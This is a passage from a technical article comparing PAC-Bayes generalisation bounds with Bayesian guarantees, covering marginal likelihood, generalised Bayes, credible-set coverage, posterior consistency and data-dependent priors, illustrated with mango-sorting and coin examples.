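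By the identity, −ln Z is the sum of a fit term and a KL term, so the penalty can be interpreted in PAC-Bayes terms. Germain and colleagues use the union bound to make the bounds for L models hold simultaneously. If the models share the same constants, the one with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest bound.

They illustrate this by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL term increases with the degree. The empirical loss falls sharply between degrees 2 and 3 and only slightly afterwards, so degree 3 has the highest marginal likelihood. Loss on 1,000 new points tends to rise beyond degree 4.

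The marginal likelihood is a less reliable guide than this example suggests. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that it measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a model to use wants to know how well its posterior will predict new data. They write the log marginal likelihood as a sum of forecasts:

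ln p(data) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every term counts equally. The first few forecasts depend mostly on the prior, and a model that makes them poorly may still predict well after seeing the whole sample.

In Lotfi and colleagues' simplest example, the data come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, and the prior on that mean is another Gaussian. Once the prior is wide, widening it further hardly changes the predictions, because the data determine the posterior. But making it ten times wider divides the marginal likelihood by about ten. Their comparison also includes a narrow prior centered in the wrong place, which predicts worse than a wide one but has a higher marginal likelihood.

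In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues used 100 noisy points from a curve that combined waves of nine frequencies. They compared a model containing all nine with a model containing only three, and gave every coefficient the same standard Gaussian prior. The larger model predicted better after about 50 points, but at 100 points its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. Its marginal likelihood did not overtake the smaller model's until 297 points. A prior that favored smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, as in the true curve, solved the problem.

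They also ranked 25 image classifiers of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are standard collections of small labelled photographs. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on new images. With wider priors the correlation was negative, although the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy.

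This last result partly reflects how the marginal likelihood was estimated. Nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of a large network exactly, so the experiment used the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a single Gaussian around one peak. Lotfi and colleagues explain that a network's posterior has many peaks, and that the approximation penalises wide priors and large numbers of parameters too heavily. The Gaussian and wave examples don't have this problem, so they are better evidence against the marginal likelihood itself.

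None of this contradicts the PAC-Bayes result, because a model with a low marginal likelihood has a loose bound but can still have a low risk. A high marginal likelihood gives a good bound only if the prior was fixed before seeing the data. The memorising learner chooses its "prior" after seeing the labels and gives them probability 1, which is the highest marginal likelihood possible, yet it predicts new labels no better than chance.

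Lotfi and colleagues produced a milder case by using a neural network as the centre of a prior over curves and training it to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. Tuning a continuous setting means choosing among infinitely many priors, so the union bound can't cover the choice and the usual guarantee no longer holds.

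As a partial remedy, they drop the early forecasts from the sum and keep those based on most of the data. This *conditional marginal likelihood* correlated positively with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors in the image experiment, apart from some large, overconfident networks. But the ordinary loss of the averaged predictions on held-out images did too, so the experiment doesn't show that a new criterion is necessary. The remedy still averages over forecasts made from smaller samples, so it can miss a model that becomes the best only near the end.

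### How many parameters count

The usual large-sample approximation to the marginal likelihood charges for every parameter. For a model with d parameters,

−ln Z ≈ n × (lowest empirical log loss) + (d/2) ln n

Twice this quantity is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC. The approximation assumes that the risk rises in every direction away from a single best parameter value. This assumption fails for neural networks, because many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

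An example with two parameters shows how much this matters. Suppose a and b are each uniform between 0 and 1, and the risk is lowest when both are zero. If the excess risk is a² + b², the region where it is below 0.0001 is a quarter-circle with prior probability 0.00008. If the model uses only the product ab and the excess risk is (ab)², the region below the same threshold runs along both axes and has prior probability 0.056. Restricting the prior to the low-risk region gives a KL divergence of 9.5 in the first model and 2.9 in the second, although both have two parameters.

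Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces d/2 with the *real log canonical threshold*, which measures how quickly the prior probability of the low-risk region shrinks as the permitted excess risk goes to zero. The threshold is 1 for the sum of squares, the same as d/2, but 1/2 for the product. Watanabe's results mostly concern a model of fixed size as the sample grows without limit.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound how much the average risk of a Gibbs posterior exceeds the risk of the best parameter value. Their bounds hold for finite samples and for losses other than log loss. They combine fit and KL divergence into one integral like Z and use the threshold to estimate it, which gives a complexity term of roughly the threshold times (ln n)/n. For neural networks and low-rank matrix completion (filling in the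 missing entries of a table with a simple underlying structure), their bounds are substantially tighter than those from classical methods that measure the size of the whole model.

The analysis helps explain why the Laplace approximation penalizes large networks heavily. It does not remove the difficulty with early forecasts, which appears even in a Gaussian model with one parameter. A user can compute the KL divergence in McAllester's bound directly from the sample, but not the threshold, because the threshold's definition involves the true risk. Wang and Yang derive the threshold, or an upper limit on it, from the structure of each model.

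### Is a loss-based posterior still Bayesian?

Gibbs posteriors let statisticians learn about one quantity without modelling everything else. For example, the packing house can estimate the median softness θ of its mangoes using the loss |θ − x| for a mango with score x, and it doesn't need a full model of how softness varies. Statisticians call this *generalised Bayes*, and those who use it disagree about whether the resulting posterior represents beliefs.

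Bissiri and colleagues argue that it does. They first claim that the value of θ with the lowest expected loss is fixed but unknown, and that someone can have prior beliefs about it even without a model of the data. They then assume that there is a valid way to update those beliefs using only the prior and the loss.

Their main requirement is *coherence*, which means that updating on two observations together must give the same result as updating on one and then the other. Multiplying each prior weight by 1/(1 + loss) would fail this requirement. If a hypothesis had a loss of 1 on each of two observations, its weight would be multiplied by 1/3 if we used them together, for a total loss of 2, but by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if we used them in turn. Multiplying by e^(−loss) meets the requirement, because e^(−1) × e^(−1) = e^(−2).

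The other requirements are milder. A larger loss must lower a hypothesis's posterior probability, and adding the same constant to every hypothesis's loss must not change the posterior. If every hypothesis has the same loss, the posterior must equal the prior. Ruling out some hypotheses before the update must give the same result as ruling them out after it. From these conditions, Bissiri and colleagues prove that the posterior must be the prior times e^(−loss), rescaled.

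*Coherence* does not determine the units of the loss. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the target θ unchanged but makes the posterior narrower or wider, and that the derivation does not guarantee a meaningful width. Log loss avoids the problem when the model is right, because probabilities must sum to one. For any other loss, the analyst has to choose η.

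McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, reject the premise that beliefs can be updated without a model of the data. They distinguish a *belief posterior*, which comes from conditioning a joint probability model of parameters and data, from a *decision posterior*, which is a distribution over actions that someone chooses after seeing the data. They prove that a loss-based posterior agrees with Bayes' theorem for all possible data only if

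loss(θ, x) = −(1/η) ln p(x | θ) + c(x)

for some likelihood p and some term c that doesn't depend on θ. In other words, after multiplication by a factor that depends only on x, e^(−η × loss) must add up to one over all possible data, for every θ.

Their example of a loss that fails is y²/(2σ²), for an observation y and an unknown spread σ. This loss falls as σ grows for every nonzero y. No likelihood behaves like this, because a model that gives some outcomes more probability has to give others less. The Gaussian log loss also contains the term ln σ, which penalises large σ.

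The median loss passes if the observations can be any real number, because the total of e^(−η|θ − x|) over x is then the same for every θ. Rescaling it gives the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at θ. The mango rules also pass, with the 38% flip rate giving the likelihood. But a packing house can use either loss without believing the corresponding likelihood. The theorem shows only that a Bayesian with a suitable model would reach the same posterior.

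McAlinn and Takanashi also offer a shortcut that checks the total of e^(−η × loss) without the factor that depends on x. As stated, this check is too strict, because an ordinary Bayesian posterior can fail it. For example, adding ln 2 to a coin model's log loss whenever the coin lands tails leaves every posterior unchanged but makes the total depend on the coin's bias.

The distinction matters for model selection because adding c(x) to a loss leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged but multiplies Z by e^(−ηc(x)). In *empirical likelihood*, a method that reweights the observations instead of assuming a distribution, two standard ways of writing the loss differ by n ln n. With 200 observations and η = 1, switching between them changes Z by a factor of about e^1060 but leaves every posterior probability the same. Two analysts could therefore agree on every posterior and still report opposite evidence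 about which model is better. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing the models' forecasts instead.

They still regard the Gibbs posterior as a rational choice, but they justify it as a decision. Under ordinary expected-utility theory, all the weight would go on the action with the lowest loss, since mixing in worse actions can't improve the average. Spreading the weight makes sense only if departing from π, a default rule much like the PAC-Bayes prior, is penalized. They assume such a penalty and require that unrelated decisions not affect one another. Within a broad family of distance measures, the penalty must then be proportional to the KL divergence, and the Gibbs posterior follows. They acknowledge that the requirement is unreasonable for problems that don't split into independent parts, such as dependent time series.

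West (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis Unqualified*, agrees that the formula comes from a decision but considers that decision fully Bayesian and sees no need for a "post-Bayesian" paradigm. The decision maker has a prior, a utility that scores each parameter value in light of the data, and a target for the expected utility. Among all distributions that meet the target, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the prior. The solution is the prior times e^(τ × utility), rescaled, with τ set to meet the target. If the utility is minus the loss, this is the Gibbs posterior with η = τ. West extends the approach to several utilities at once and to "predictively oriented" posteriors, where ρ is judged by its averaged forecasts.

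West's result is compatible with the theorem of McAlinn and Takanashi, because he counts more than conditioning as Bayesian analysis. The weak point is that the analyst has to choose a target for the expected utility. For the coin, let the utility be the log-likelihood of the ten tosses, whose average under the uniform prior is −10. A target of −5.46 gives Beta(9, 3), the ordinary posterior. A target of −5.24 gives Beta(17, 5), which is what Bayes' rule would give if every toss had happened twice. Nothing in the procedure singles out the first target over the second, so to recover Bayes' rule the analyst has to aim for the expected log-likelihood under the Bayesian posterior, or set τ = 1 directly, as West also allows.

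The choice matters if the posterior is supposed to give betting odds. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) accepts that users of generalised Bayes must be prepared to offer odds according to their posterior, like any other Bayesian. Suppose an analyst believes that the tosses are independent and has a uniform prior on the bias. Before the first toss, this commits them to a 3.3% probability, conditional on eight of the ten tosses landing heads, that the coin doesn't favour heads. If they then adopt Beta(17, 5) as their posterior, they will quote 0.4% for the same bet. An opponent could sell them the bet at the earlier price, to be cancelled unless eight tosses land heads, and buy it back at the later one. The opponent would make money if eight tosses landed heads and lose nothing otherwise.

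This argument doesn't apply to an analyst who has only a loss for the median, because that analyst never made the earlier commitment. The view of Bissiri and colleagues is easier to defend in this case, but the analyst also has no model of the data against which to check the odds.

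## What each guarantee says, and about what

A Bayesian and a PAC-Bayes learner may end with the same distribution over hypotheses but have different guarantees about it. In the Bayesian guarantee, the sample is fixed and the unknown parameter is random, whereas in the PAC-Bayes guarantee, the data distribution is fixed and the sample is random.

### The two statements in full

Write B(ρ, S) for the right-hand side of a PAC-Bayes bound, computed from the sample S. The guarantee is:

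The PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to every data distribution, every prior π chosen independently of S, and every δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of S, the bound R(ρ) ≤ B(ρ, S) holds for all ρ simultaneously.

The Bayesian guarantee concerns a *credible set* C(S), a region of parameter values that contains, say, 95% of the posterior:

For the sample S in hand: P(θ ∈ C(S) | S) = 0.95.

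This probability comes from the prior and the likelihood, and it has no "for every data distribution" in front of it.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

The Bayesian statement also has a repeated-sampling interpretation. Suppose θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the likelihood at θ. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) explains why credible sets then have exactly their stated coverage. The pair of θ and data has the same joint distribution as if the data were drawn first and θ were then drawn from the posterior given those data. So a region holding 95% of the posterior contains θ 95% of the time.

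This coverage is an average over the prior, and it can vary a lot from one parameter value to another. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement is θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. After a single measurement y, the 95% credible interval is y/2 ± 1.39. This interval contains θ in 99.4% of repetitions if θ is 0, 96% if θ is 1, 78% if θ is 2 and 41% if θ is 3. Values near 3 are rare under the prior, so the average is still exactly 95%. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that a simulation with one parameter value from the centre of the prior will tend to show too much coverage.

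Statisticians use the average to test software. They draw many parameters from the prior, simulate data from each, and count how often the computed intervals contain the parameter. When Cai and colleagues deliberately shrank the posterior's standard deviation to a third of its correct value, this procedure detected the error and led to a correction factor of 3.08. Drawing the parameters from the posterior for the observed data would concentrate the test on plausible values, but even exact posteriors generally fail that version of the test.

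If the prior is right, the coverage also holds among repetitions that produced the same data. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) demonstrates this with simulated coins. Suppose a mint makes coins whose probabilities of heads are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and we collect the coins that land heads 8 times in 10 tosses. About 3.3% of them won't favour heads, which is the posterior probability calculated earlier. But if the mint makes only fair coins, none of the collected coins favours heads, so the correct figure is 100%. The paper likewise limits its result to priors that match the process that generates the parameters.

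### Parameters, predictions and risks

A PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average loss of ρ on new data. It doesn't give an interval for a parameter or a probability for a single prediction.

In the mango example, the posterior with a 10% flip rate puts about 83% on rule 6, 9% on rule 7 and 8% on rule 5. For a mango with a softness score of 9.5, all three rules predict "ripe", and the Bayesian gives a probability of 90% that it is. For a score of 5.5, only rule 5 predicts "ripe", and the probability is 16%. The PAC-Bayes bound for the same posterior is 0.262, whatever the next mango's score. Among mangoes that score between 5 and 6, the error rate could be far above 0.262 as long as it is lower elsewhere. The Bayesian's probabilities for each score are more useful for deciding which mangoes to cut open, but they depend on the assumption that labels flip at the same rate for every score.

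The packing house also can't use a bound computed from the sample to tell whether another rule would do better. Alquier distinguishes such *empirical* bounds from *oracle* bounds, which compare the learner's risk with the lowest risk available. An oracle bound contains unknown risks, so nobody can compute a numerical certificate from it, but it shows how quickly the learner approaches the best rule. For nine rules with equal prior weights and δ = 0.05, one of McAllester's bounds implies that the rule with the fewest mistakes on 200 mangoes has a risk within 0.243 of the best rule's. With 20,000 mangoes, the margin is 0.024.

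### What the Bayesian gains from more data

Bayesian large-sample theorems concern the parameter itself. A posterior is *consistent* at a parameter value if, when the data come from that value, the posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability near that value.

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that, under very general conditions, the posterior is consistent for every parameter value except possibly a set with prior probability zero. The data must be i.i.d. from a distribution in the model, and different parameter values must give different distributions. The set of exceptions can be very large. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a prior that puts all its weight on θ = 0. Doob's theorem applies, but the posterior stays at θ = 0 whatever the data, so it is wrong for every other value of θ. Even with a better prior, as *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*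 (2018) acknowledges, the theorem can't be used to determine whether consistency holds at a particular point.

The statistician David Freedman fully determined when the posterior is consistent for observations with finitely many possible outcomes, such as coin flips or die rolls. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, it is consistent exactly at the values in the prior's support, meaning those whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. For a coin, a prior whose support includes every possible bias therefore gives a consistent posterior whatever the true bias is.

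It isn't enough for softness scores on an infinitely fine scale. Here the unknown is a distribution of scores, and a common prior over distributions is the *Dirichlet process*, which has a base distribution H and a positive number α. With α = 1, the first score is drawn from H. After that, the nth score is a fresh draw from H with probability 1/n and otherwise repeats an earlier score.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) discusses a prior that gives half its weight to the Dirichlet process and half to H itself. Let H be uniform from 0 to 10, and let the true scores be uniform from 4 to 6. Suppose ten scores arrive, all different. Their probability density under the Dirichlet process is their density under H times 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/10, because every score had to be a fresh draw from H. The posterior therefore favours H by 10! to one, or about 3.6 million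 to one. This ratio doesn't depend on where the scores lie, and every further score strengthens the wrong conclusion. This happens even though the prior gave positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the truth, in the sense of giving similar probabilities to intervals.

Freedman and Persi Diaconis found a less contrived case in 1986. They estimated an unknown centre from measurements with symmetric errors, using a version of the Dirichlet process as the prior for the error distribution. For some error distributions, the estimated centre keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth. According to *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015), statisticians believed before this example that most priors worked well. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* argues that many people now wrongly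 assume that only pathological priors fail.

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found conditions that rule out such failures at a given true distribution P₀. The prior must give positive probability to {P : KL(P₀‖P) < ε} for every positive ε, and statistical tests must exist that separate P₀ from the distributions outside any neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero. The prior in the softness example fails the KL condition because the divergence of the true distribution from H is ln 5, and its divergence from anything the Dirichlet process generates is infinite, since those distributions put all their weight on separate points. Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) gives a model in which no prior satisfies the KL condition but the posterior is still consistent.

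The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* gives a stronger guarantee for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. If the model is correct, the likelihood is smooth, and the prior density is positive and continuous around the true value, then the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the sample grows. This Gaussian is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate and has the same spread that the estimate has over repeated samples. Jewson concludes that credible sets are also confidence sets in the limit, so their coverage holds at each parameter value and not only on average.

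With a uniform prior and 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior has mean 0.799 and standard deviation 0.0126. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0.800, and its standard error is also 0.0126. In the Gaussian example, coverage at θ = 3 rises from 41% after one measurement to 94% after 100. Credible sets generally lose this coverage if the model is wrong.

### Two classifiers and 500 examples

*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be used to compare the sizes of the two guarantees. Two classifiers have equal prior weight. On a sample of 500 i.i.d. examples, one makes no mistakes and the other makes 250.

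Picard-Weibel and colleagues use Catoni's bound with λ = 0.01. Their λ is the inverse of the one in the proof given earlier, so it corresponds to λ = 100 here. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the weight of the poor classifier by e⁻⁵⁰, which leaves almost everything on the flawless one. Its empirical risk is 0 and its KL divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. With δ = 0.05, the bound is

0 + 100/(8 × 500) + (0.69 + 3.00)/100 = 0.062

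The kl form, which bounds kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) instead of the difference between the risks, gives a lower limit. Since kl(0‖R) = −ln(1−R), the version in Laviolette, in *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, becomes

−ln(1−R) ≤ [ln 2 + ln(2√500/0.05)]/500 = 0.0150

so R is at most 1.5%.

Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* also gives a simpler method that uses the binomial distribution directly. For one classifier chosen in advance, the limit is the highest error rate R at which the probability of making this few mistakes is still δ. If the classifier makes no mistakes, R is the solution of (1−R)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05. When the classifier is chosen from several, Langford multiplies δ by its prior probability, which is 1/2 here.

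A Bayesian can assume that one of the two classifiers gives the true label, flipped with an unknown probability, and put a uniform prior on that probability. The data then favour the classifier with no observed errors by about 10¹⁴⁹ to one. The posterior for its error rate is Beta(1, 501), which puts 95% probability on rates below 0.60%.

| Method | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Catoni's bound, λ = 100 | 6.2% |
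| kl bound, Langford's version | 2.0% |
| kl bound, Laviolette's version | 1.5% |
| Exact binomial, choice of two classifiers | 0.74% |
| Exact binomial, one classifier fixed in advance | 0.60% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior on the flip rate | 0.60% |

The gap between 6.2% and 1.5% comes mainly from how the two bounds handle variance. Catoni's bound relies on Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for losses as variable as those of a classifier that errs half the time. The losses of a classifier that rarely errs vary much less, and the kl form accounts for this. Using the best λ, about 121, lowers Catoni's bound only to 6.1%.

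Most of the remaining gap comes from the factor 2√n in the logarithm, which adds 3.8 to a numerator that would otherwise be 3.7. In return, the kl bound covers every ρ, including distributions over infinitely many classifiers. The choice between two classifiers accounts for the difference between 0.74% and 0.60%.

The Bayesian limit is the lowest in the table, but it is sound here. With i.i.d. data, the number of mistakes a fixed classifier makes is binomial whatever the data distribution, so the binomial likelihood is correct. The uniform prior has about the same effect as one extra example without a mistake, so the credible limit almost equals the exact binomial limit.

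The Bayesian limit is not adjusted for choosing the better of two classifiers. An adjustment would matter if both had true error rates just above 0.6% and made their mistakes independently, because at least one would then make no mistakes in nearly 10% of samples, and the limit would fail too often. Here the other classifier made 250 mistakes, which almost rules out that case. A PAC-Bayes bound has to hold for every distribution, including those where the two classifiers have similar error rates.

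PAC-Bayes bounds can be this loose on real data too. Rasmussen and Williams, in their textbook on Gaussian processes, describe an experiment by Matthias Seeger on telling handwritten 2s from 3s. With 5,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate was 7.6%, while the error rate on held-out digits was about 2%. They still consider the result impressive, because many PAC bounds are hard to bring below 100%.

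### What a bad prior does

If the flawless classifier had a prior probability of one in a million, the kl bound would rise only from 1.5% to 4.0%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best bound a learner can reach depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over empirical risks. The prior needs enough weight on good predictors, so its average risk can be a poor guide to the bound. A prior that puts all its weight on a classifier with a 10% empirical risk has a lower average risk than the two-classifier prior (10% against 25%) but a higher Catoni bound (15.5% against 6.2%).

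The one-in-a-million prior would hardly affect the Bayesian's conclusion, because odds of 10¹⁴⁹ overwhelm it. A confident prior on the flip rate does more harm. Suppose the better classifier makes 50 mistakes in 500, and the Bayesian's prior on its error rate is Beta(10, 990), equivalent to having already seen 1,000 labels with ten mistakes. The posterior is Beta(60, 1440), with a mean of 4.0% and a 95% upper limit of 4.9%. If those earlier labels never existed and the true rate is near the observed 10%, the Bayesian is confident in an estimate that is far too low. The kl bound, with equal prior weights on the two classifiers, gives an upper limit of 16%. With 50,000 labels and the same proportion of mistakes, the Bayesian's mean would be 9.8%, so enough data eventually outweighs this prior.

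*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the tighter guarantees that rely on a model's assumptions when someone can check those assumptions, and falling back on PAC-Bayes when the model is doubtful.

Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested good and bad priors on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The aim was to estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the car can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. They estimated these values in the original task and centred a Gaussian prior on the estimates. They then changed the task, collected 100 short runs and formed a range of posteriors that gave the prior a weight between 0 (new data only) and 1 (the Bayesian posterior). They used a PAC-Bayes bound to choose the weight.

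| Average squared error over 100 trials | Similar task | Very different task |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian posterior | 1.03 | 2.38 |
| PAC-Bayes choice | 1.03 | 0.07 |

In the similar task, the car's acceleration had twice its original effect, and selection using the bound gave the prior full weight. In the other task, the reward fell as the car climbed, and the same method gave the prior an average weight of 0.06.

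This test used an unusually rigid form of Bayesian inference. The prior and the new estimate had the same variance, so the posterior mean was halfway between the old values and the new ones, no matter how far apart they were. A Bayesian who doubted that the tasks were alike could have treated the prior's variance as unknown and used the data to widen it. The result is strong evidence against holding a borrowed prior with fixed confidence, but weaker evidence against Bayesian inference in general.

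### The sample in hand

Bayesians object that, however tight the bound, the 95% in a PAC-Bayes guarantee is an average over all the samples someone might have drawn, but a person who has already drawn a sample wants to know about that one. Rasmussen and Williams point out that the bound doesn't imply a 95% guarantee among samples with a particular empirical risk. It could fail mostly on the samples that look best, those with the lowest empirical risk.

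This can happen even with a single classifier whose true error rate is 1%. On 500 examples with δ = 0.05, the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate is 0.60% after no mistakes, 0.95% after one and 1.25% after two. The limit therefore fails on every sample with fewer than two mistakes and holds on all the others. These failures make up 4.0% of samples, within the 5% that δ allows, but they include every sample with no mistakes.

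Foong (2020), in *On the Interpretation of PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds*, describes the learner as deliberately forgetting the data to get a guarantee. He compares this to guessing a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Before any other evidence, the number is at most 95 with probability 95%. If a signal with an unknown amount of noise then suggests that the number is above 95, someone could ignore it and still claim 95%, but Foong thinks most people would find that unsatisfactory. He tentatively concludes that a standard PAC-Bayes bound is valid before the learner sees the data but is no longer a valid basis for inference afterwards.

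The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAC-Bayes, because the learner uses the sample to calculate the empirical risk and the KL divergence. Only the confidence level does not depend on the sample. Frequentists usually reply that this level describes a method. As with the thousand packing houses, an inspector who applies the method to many samples can expect at most about 5% of the limits to fail, and need not share anyone's beliefs. Langford describes the bound as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a prior, receives the examples and chooses a posterior, and the verifier then computes the limit.

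Foong replies that one could just as well count only the runs with the same training loss, and that he knows of no useful PAC-Bayes bound for those runs. For a fixed classifier, no such bound can hold for every distribution. Suppose a method reports an error bound b below 1 whenever the classifier makes no training errors. Under some distribution, the classifier's true error rate is between b and 1, but it still makes no errors on a few of the possible training sets. The bound is wrong for all of those training sets.

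The objection is correct that nobody should read the 95% as the probability that the bound holds for their own sample. But a Bayesian can compute that probability only by assuming how common different error rates are. Under a uniform prior, 5% of classifiers that make no errors on 500 examples have true error rates above 0.60%. If an inspector's classifiers all had true error rates of 1%, that share would be 100%.

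## Priors built from data

A PAC-Bayes bound is tight only if the prior gives reasonable weight to the predictors that the learner ends up with. Such a prior is hard to write down for a large model without looking at data. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) observes that the KL divergence often dominates the bound, because the divergence is small only when the prior is close to the posterior. In the earlier example of a network with a million weights, the divergence of 5,000 added about 0.20 to the empirical risk. Several methods use data to shape the prior while keeping the guarantee, but each has a drawback.

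### An easy problem that defeats fixed priors

Fixed priors can fail on small models too. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, study classifiers with a single cut-off on a scale, like the packing house's rules. These classifiers are easy to learn. If some cut-off never errs, fewer than 50 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any cut-off that fits them has a risk below 1/4, however many values the scale has.

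Livni and Moran prove that PAC-Bayes bounds can't explain this success. For every learner and every number N, there is a distribution on which some cut-off never errs, but where, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds N or the risk exceeds 1/4. This is true for every prior, including priors chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

For example, suppose a measurement has a million equally likely values, each a thousand times the one before, and the true cut-off is halfway along the list. The learner sees 200 examples and draws its cut-off uniformly from the gap between the largest "unripe" value and the smallest "ripe" one. Because of the spacing, at least 99.9% of that gap lies between the smallest "ripe" value in the sample and the value just before it on the list, so the learner almost always puts its cut-off there, on average about 5,000 places too high.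 Its risk is only about 0.5%, but the cut-off's position varies by thousands of places from sample to sample, and no prior can give much weight to all of them. The lowest average KL divergence any prior can achieve is about 9.5, and it grows by 2.3 whenever the list becomes ten times longer, although the risk stays the same.

A different learner, such as one that considers only 20 cut-offs spaced evenly along the list, would do well on this distribution. A uniform prior over those cut-offs would keep the divergence at or below ln 20 ≈ 3.0. But the cut-offs would be useless if all the data fell between two neighboring ones. Under the theorem, every learner does badly on some distribution, though that distribution can differ from one learner to another.

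The general proof uses Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. A large enough scale always contains a big set of values on which the learner responds almost entirely to the order of the examples and hardly at all to their sizes. If the learner succeeds, its predictions must jump from "unripe" towards "ripe" at one of the sample points. That point could have been almost any value in a long stretch, so a fixed prior will usually have given little weight to the resulting posterior.

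The theorem's lower bound on the divergence is weak for realistic scales, because it depends on the number of possible values through a logarithm applied once for every example in the sample. Taking the natural logarithm just four times reduces 10⁸⁰ to less than 1. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on the size of the scale perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. In the example with a million values, the kl bound with the best prior is still about 7.6% for a typical sample.

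The theorem covers only priors that don't depend on the sample, so it can't be applied to the full sample when the prior is built from part of it. The learner could instead use 100 of the 200 examples to choose a cut-off, put all the prior weight on it and leave it there. The KL divergence is then zero, and if the cut-off makes no mistakes on the other 100 examples, the kl bound computed from those examples is 5.8%, however long the list of cut-offs is. This is just a test on held-out data, since no learning happens after the first half. A less extreme prior would spread its weight evenly over the 101 cut-offs that separate the first 100 values. The learner could then still choose among those cut-offs, and the KL divergence would be at most ln 101 = 4.6.

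*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) offers another solution. It pairs each real example with an imaginary one and lets the prior depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair was real. Cut-offs can divide 400 values in only 401 ways, so a suitable prior keeps the divergence to about ln 400 = 6.0, whatever the scale. The resulting bound shrinks as (ln n)/n, even when some labels are wrong at random.

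### Splitting the sample

The simplest way to build a prior from data is to divide the sample in two. The learner uses the first part to construct the prior and the second to compute the bound. The posterior may still depend on all the data, because the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. The drawback is that n in the bound counts only the examples in the second part.

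This would loosen the packing house's bound. Suppose it uses the first 100 mangoes to build a prior with 90% of its weight on rule 6, and the rule makes 10 mistakes on the other 100. The KL divergence for rule 6 falls from 2.77 to 0.11, but the bound rises from 0.251 to 0.275, using the sharper version of McAllester's bound in both cases. The divergence was already small, so the better prior lowers the bound by less than the smaller sample raises it.

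For the network with a million weights and 60,000 examples, splitting the data helps if training on half of it moves the centre of the prior halfway to the final weights. Halving the distance divides the KL divergence by four, from 5,000 to 1,250. The bound divides this by half as many examples, so the square-root term falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, trace the method to a 2007 paper by Ambroladze and colleagues, who found that giving up part of the sample doesn't always help.

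Dziugaite and colleagues worked out when it does. They use a bound of the form

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ)/β + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / (2β(1−β)n)

where β is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. For a given learner, the data-independent prior that minimises the average of this bound is again the average posterior over all samples, E[ρ(S)], which depends on the unknown data distribution. They call it the *oracle prior*. If the first m examples may inform the prior, the best choice becomes the average posterior over all samples that begin with those m examples.

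Using m examples in this way improves the average bound if it lowers the KL divergence per remaining example enough. Suppose the oracle prior gives an average divergence of 500 on 1,000 examples, or 0.5 per example. If 240 examples (24%) go into the prior, 760 remain, and the divergence has to fall by more than 24%, to below 380, to reduce that ratio. To improve the bound, it has to fall slightly further, because ln(1/δ) is now divided by a smaller number and because the learner may fit the remaining examples less well than the first 240.

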